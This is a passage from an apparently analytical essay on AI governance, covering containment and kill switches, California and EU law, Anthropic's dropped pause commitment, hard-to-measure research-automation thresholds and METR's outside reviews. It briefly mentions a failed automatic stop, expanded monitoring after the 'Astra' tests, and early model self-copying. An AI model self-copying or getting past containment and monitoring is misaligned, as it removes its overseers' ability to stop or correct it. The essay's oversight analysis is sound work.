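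None of these measures, as described so far, requires a developer to have working containment before it starts training. The control standards due in January could require this, but they would rest on a voluntary accord. A kill switch is part of containment, and California is sensible to insist on regular checks, given that OpenAI's automatic stop failed two days after Newsom signed the order. But Stan reports that experts doubt one switch would be enough, since large models run in data centres around the world designed to have no single point of failure, and the developer may not control all of them.

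The binding rules are older and concern the companies' own frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from their internal use of models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, including risks from development. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit both laws. GovAI credits company policies like Anthropic's with providing a foundation for these laws. California's law makes it harder for a company to ignore its published plan, but the company still writes the plan and can change it. Neither law explicitly requires containment to be ready before training begins.

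### Why commitments slip

Anthropic said it abandoned the unconditional pause because of competition. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research.

An example with invented numbers shows how large an assumption this argument requires. Suppose that each of five developers independently has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. If one developer stops, the chance falls only to 7.8%, and that developer bears the whole loss from stopping. If all five stopped, the risk would be zero, which is why Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. But a careful developer's departure makes the world less safe only if it makes the others more dangerous. Just to cancel the benefit, the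 risk from each of the remaining four would have to rise by about a quarter, to 2.5%. A company with a strong influence on its rivals might have that large an effect, but every company in a race has a reason to believe it is that influential.

Some thresholds are also very hard to measure. Anthropic would consider its research threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled and automation was plausibly a large part of the reason. In July 2026 it clarified that overall progress must double. If progress would have fallen to half its old speed without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to normal, the threshold has not been crossed, even though the tools have doubled the speed of progress. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect the beginning of runaway improvement, not steady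 progress. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The newest models score near the top of Anthropic's best research tasks, so these tests cannot show how far each model exceeds the pass mark. In February 2026, before these results, Anthropic said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached the research threshold, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Hope and commercial pressure can more easily influence a subjective judgement.

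The people who judge whether a threshold has been crossed work for the company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next. The board and the trust must approve the decision only if it depends heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those of its rivals. The company has an immediate financial reason to call the evidence unclear, because declaring a threshold crossed may mean delaying a product worth billions.

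Outside reviewers can correct some of this. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, has close social ties to AI companies, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR acknowledges the ties. But its reviews in May, October and November contained conclusions that Anthropic would not have chosen, so it is independent enough to disagree in public.

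Readers may still be unable to check the reasons for a disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, since helping rivals would worsen the race, but the public then has to rely on METR, which can see the evidence but has no power to stop the training.

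### When a looser rule is justified

Developers have a serious argument for rules that change. Tests fixed in 2023 would be nearly useless for the models of 2026, and a fixed list of safeguards would leave out protections against attacks nobody had yet seen. Anthropic found lists of controls for future models too rigid, so it now asks what argument would show that a model is safe. Developers can also use flexibility to make rules stricter. After the Astra tests, OpenAI took only days to extend its monitoring to every use of the model with tools, far faster than a legislature could have amended a law.

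Recombinant DNA research is the best precedent for this defence, because biologists also relaxed their first rules. But they did so after experiments suggested that the hazard was smaller than they had feared. Some of Anthropic's changes were similar, such as its conclusion that early forms of self-copying did not need the stronger safeguards. Its most important change, however, was to remove its unconditional promise to pause because of what competitors might do, in a situation that it said had not yet arisen. That differs from the biologists' reason because competitors' actions do not make a model less dangerous.

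A developer could keep most of the flexibility by letting stricter rules take effect at once and applying looser rules only to models it has not begun to train. It could also give someone outside the company a veto over looser rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.
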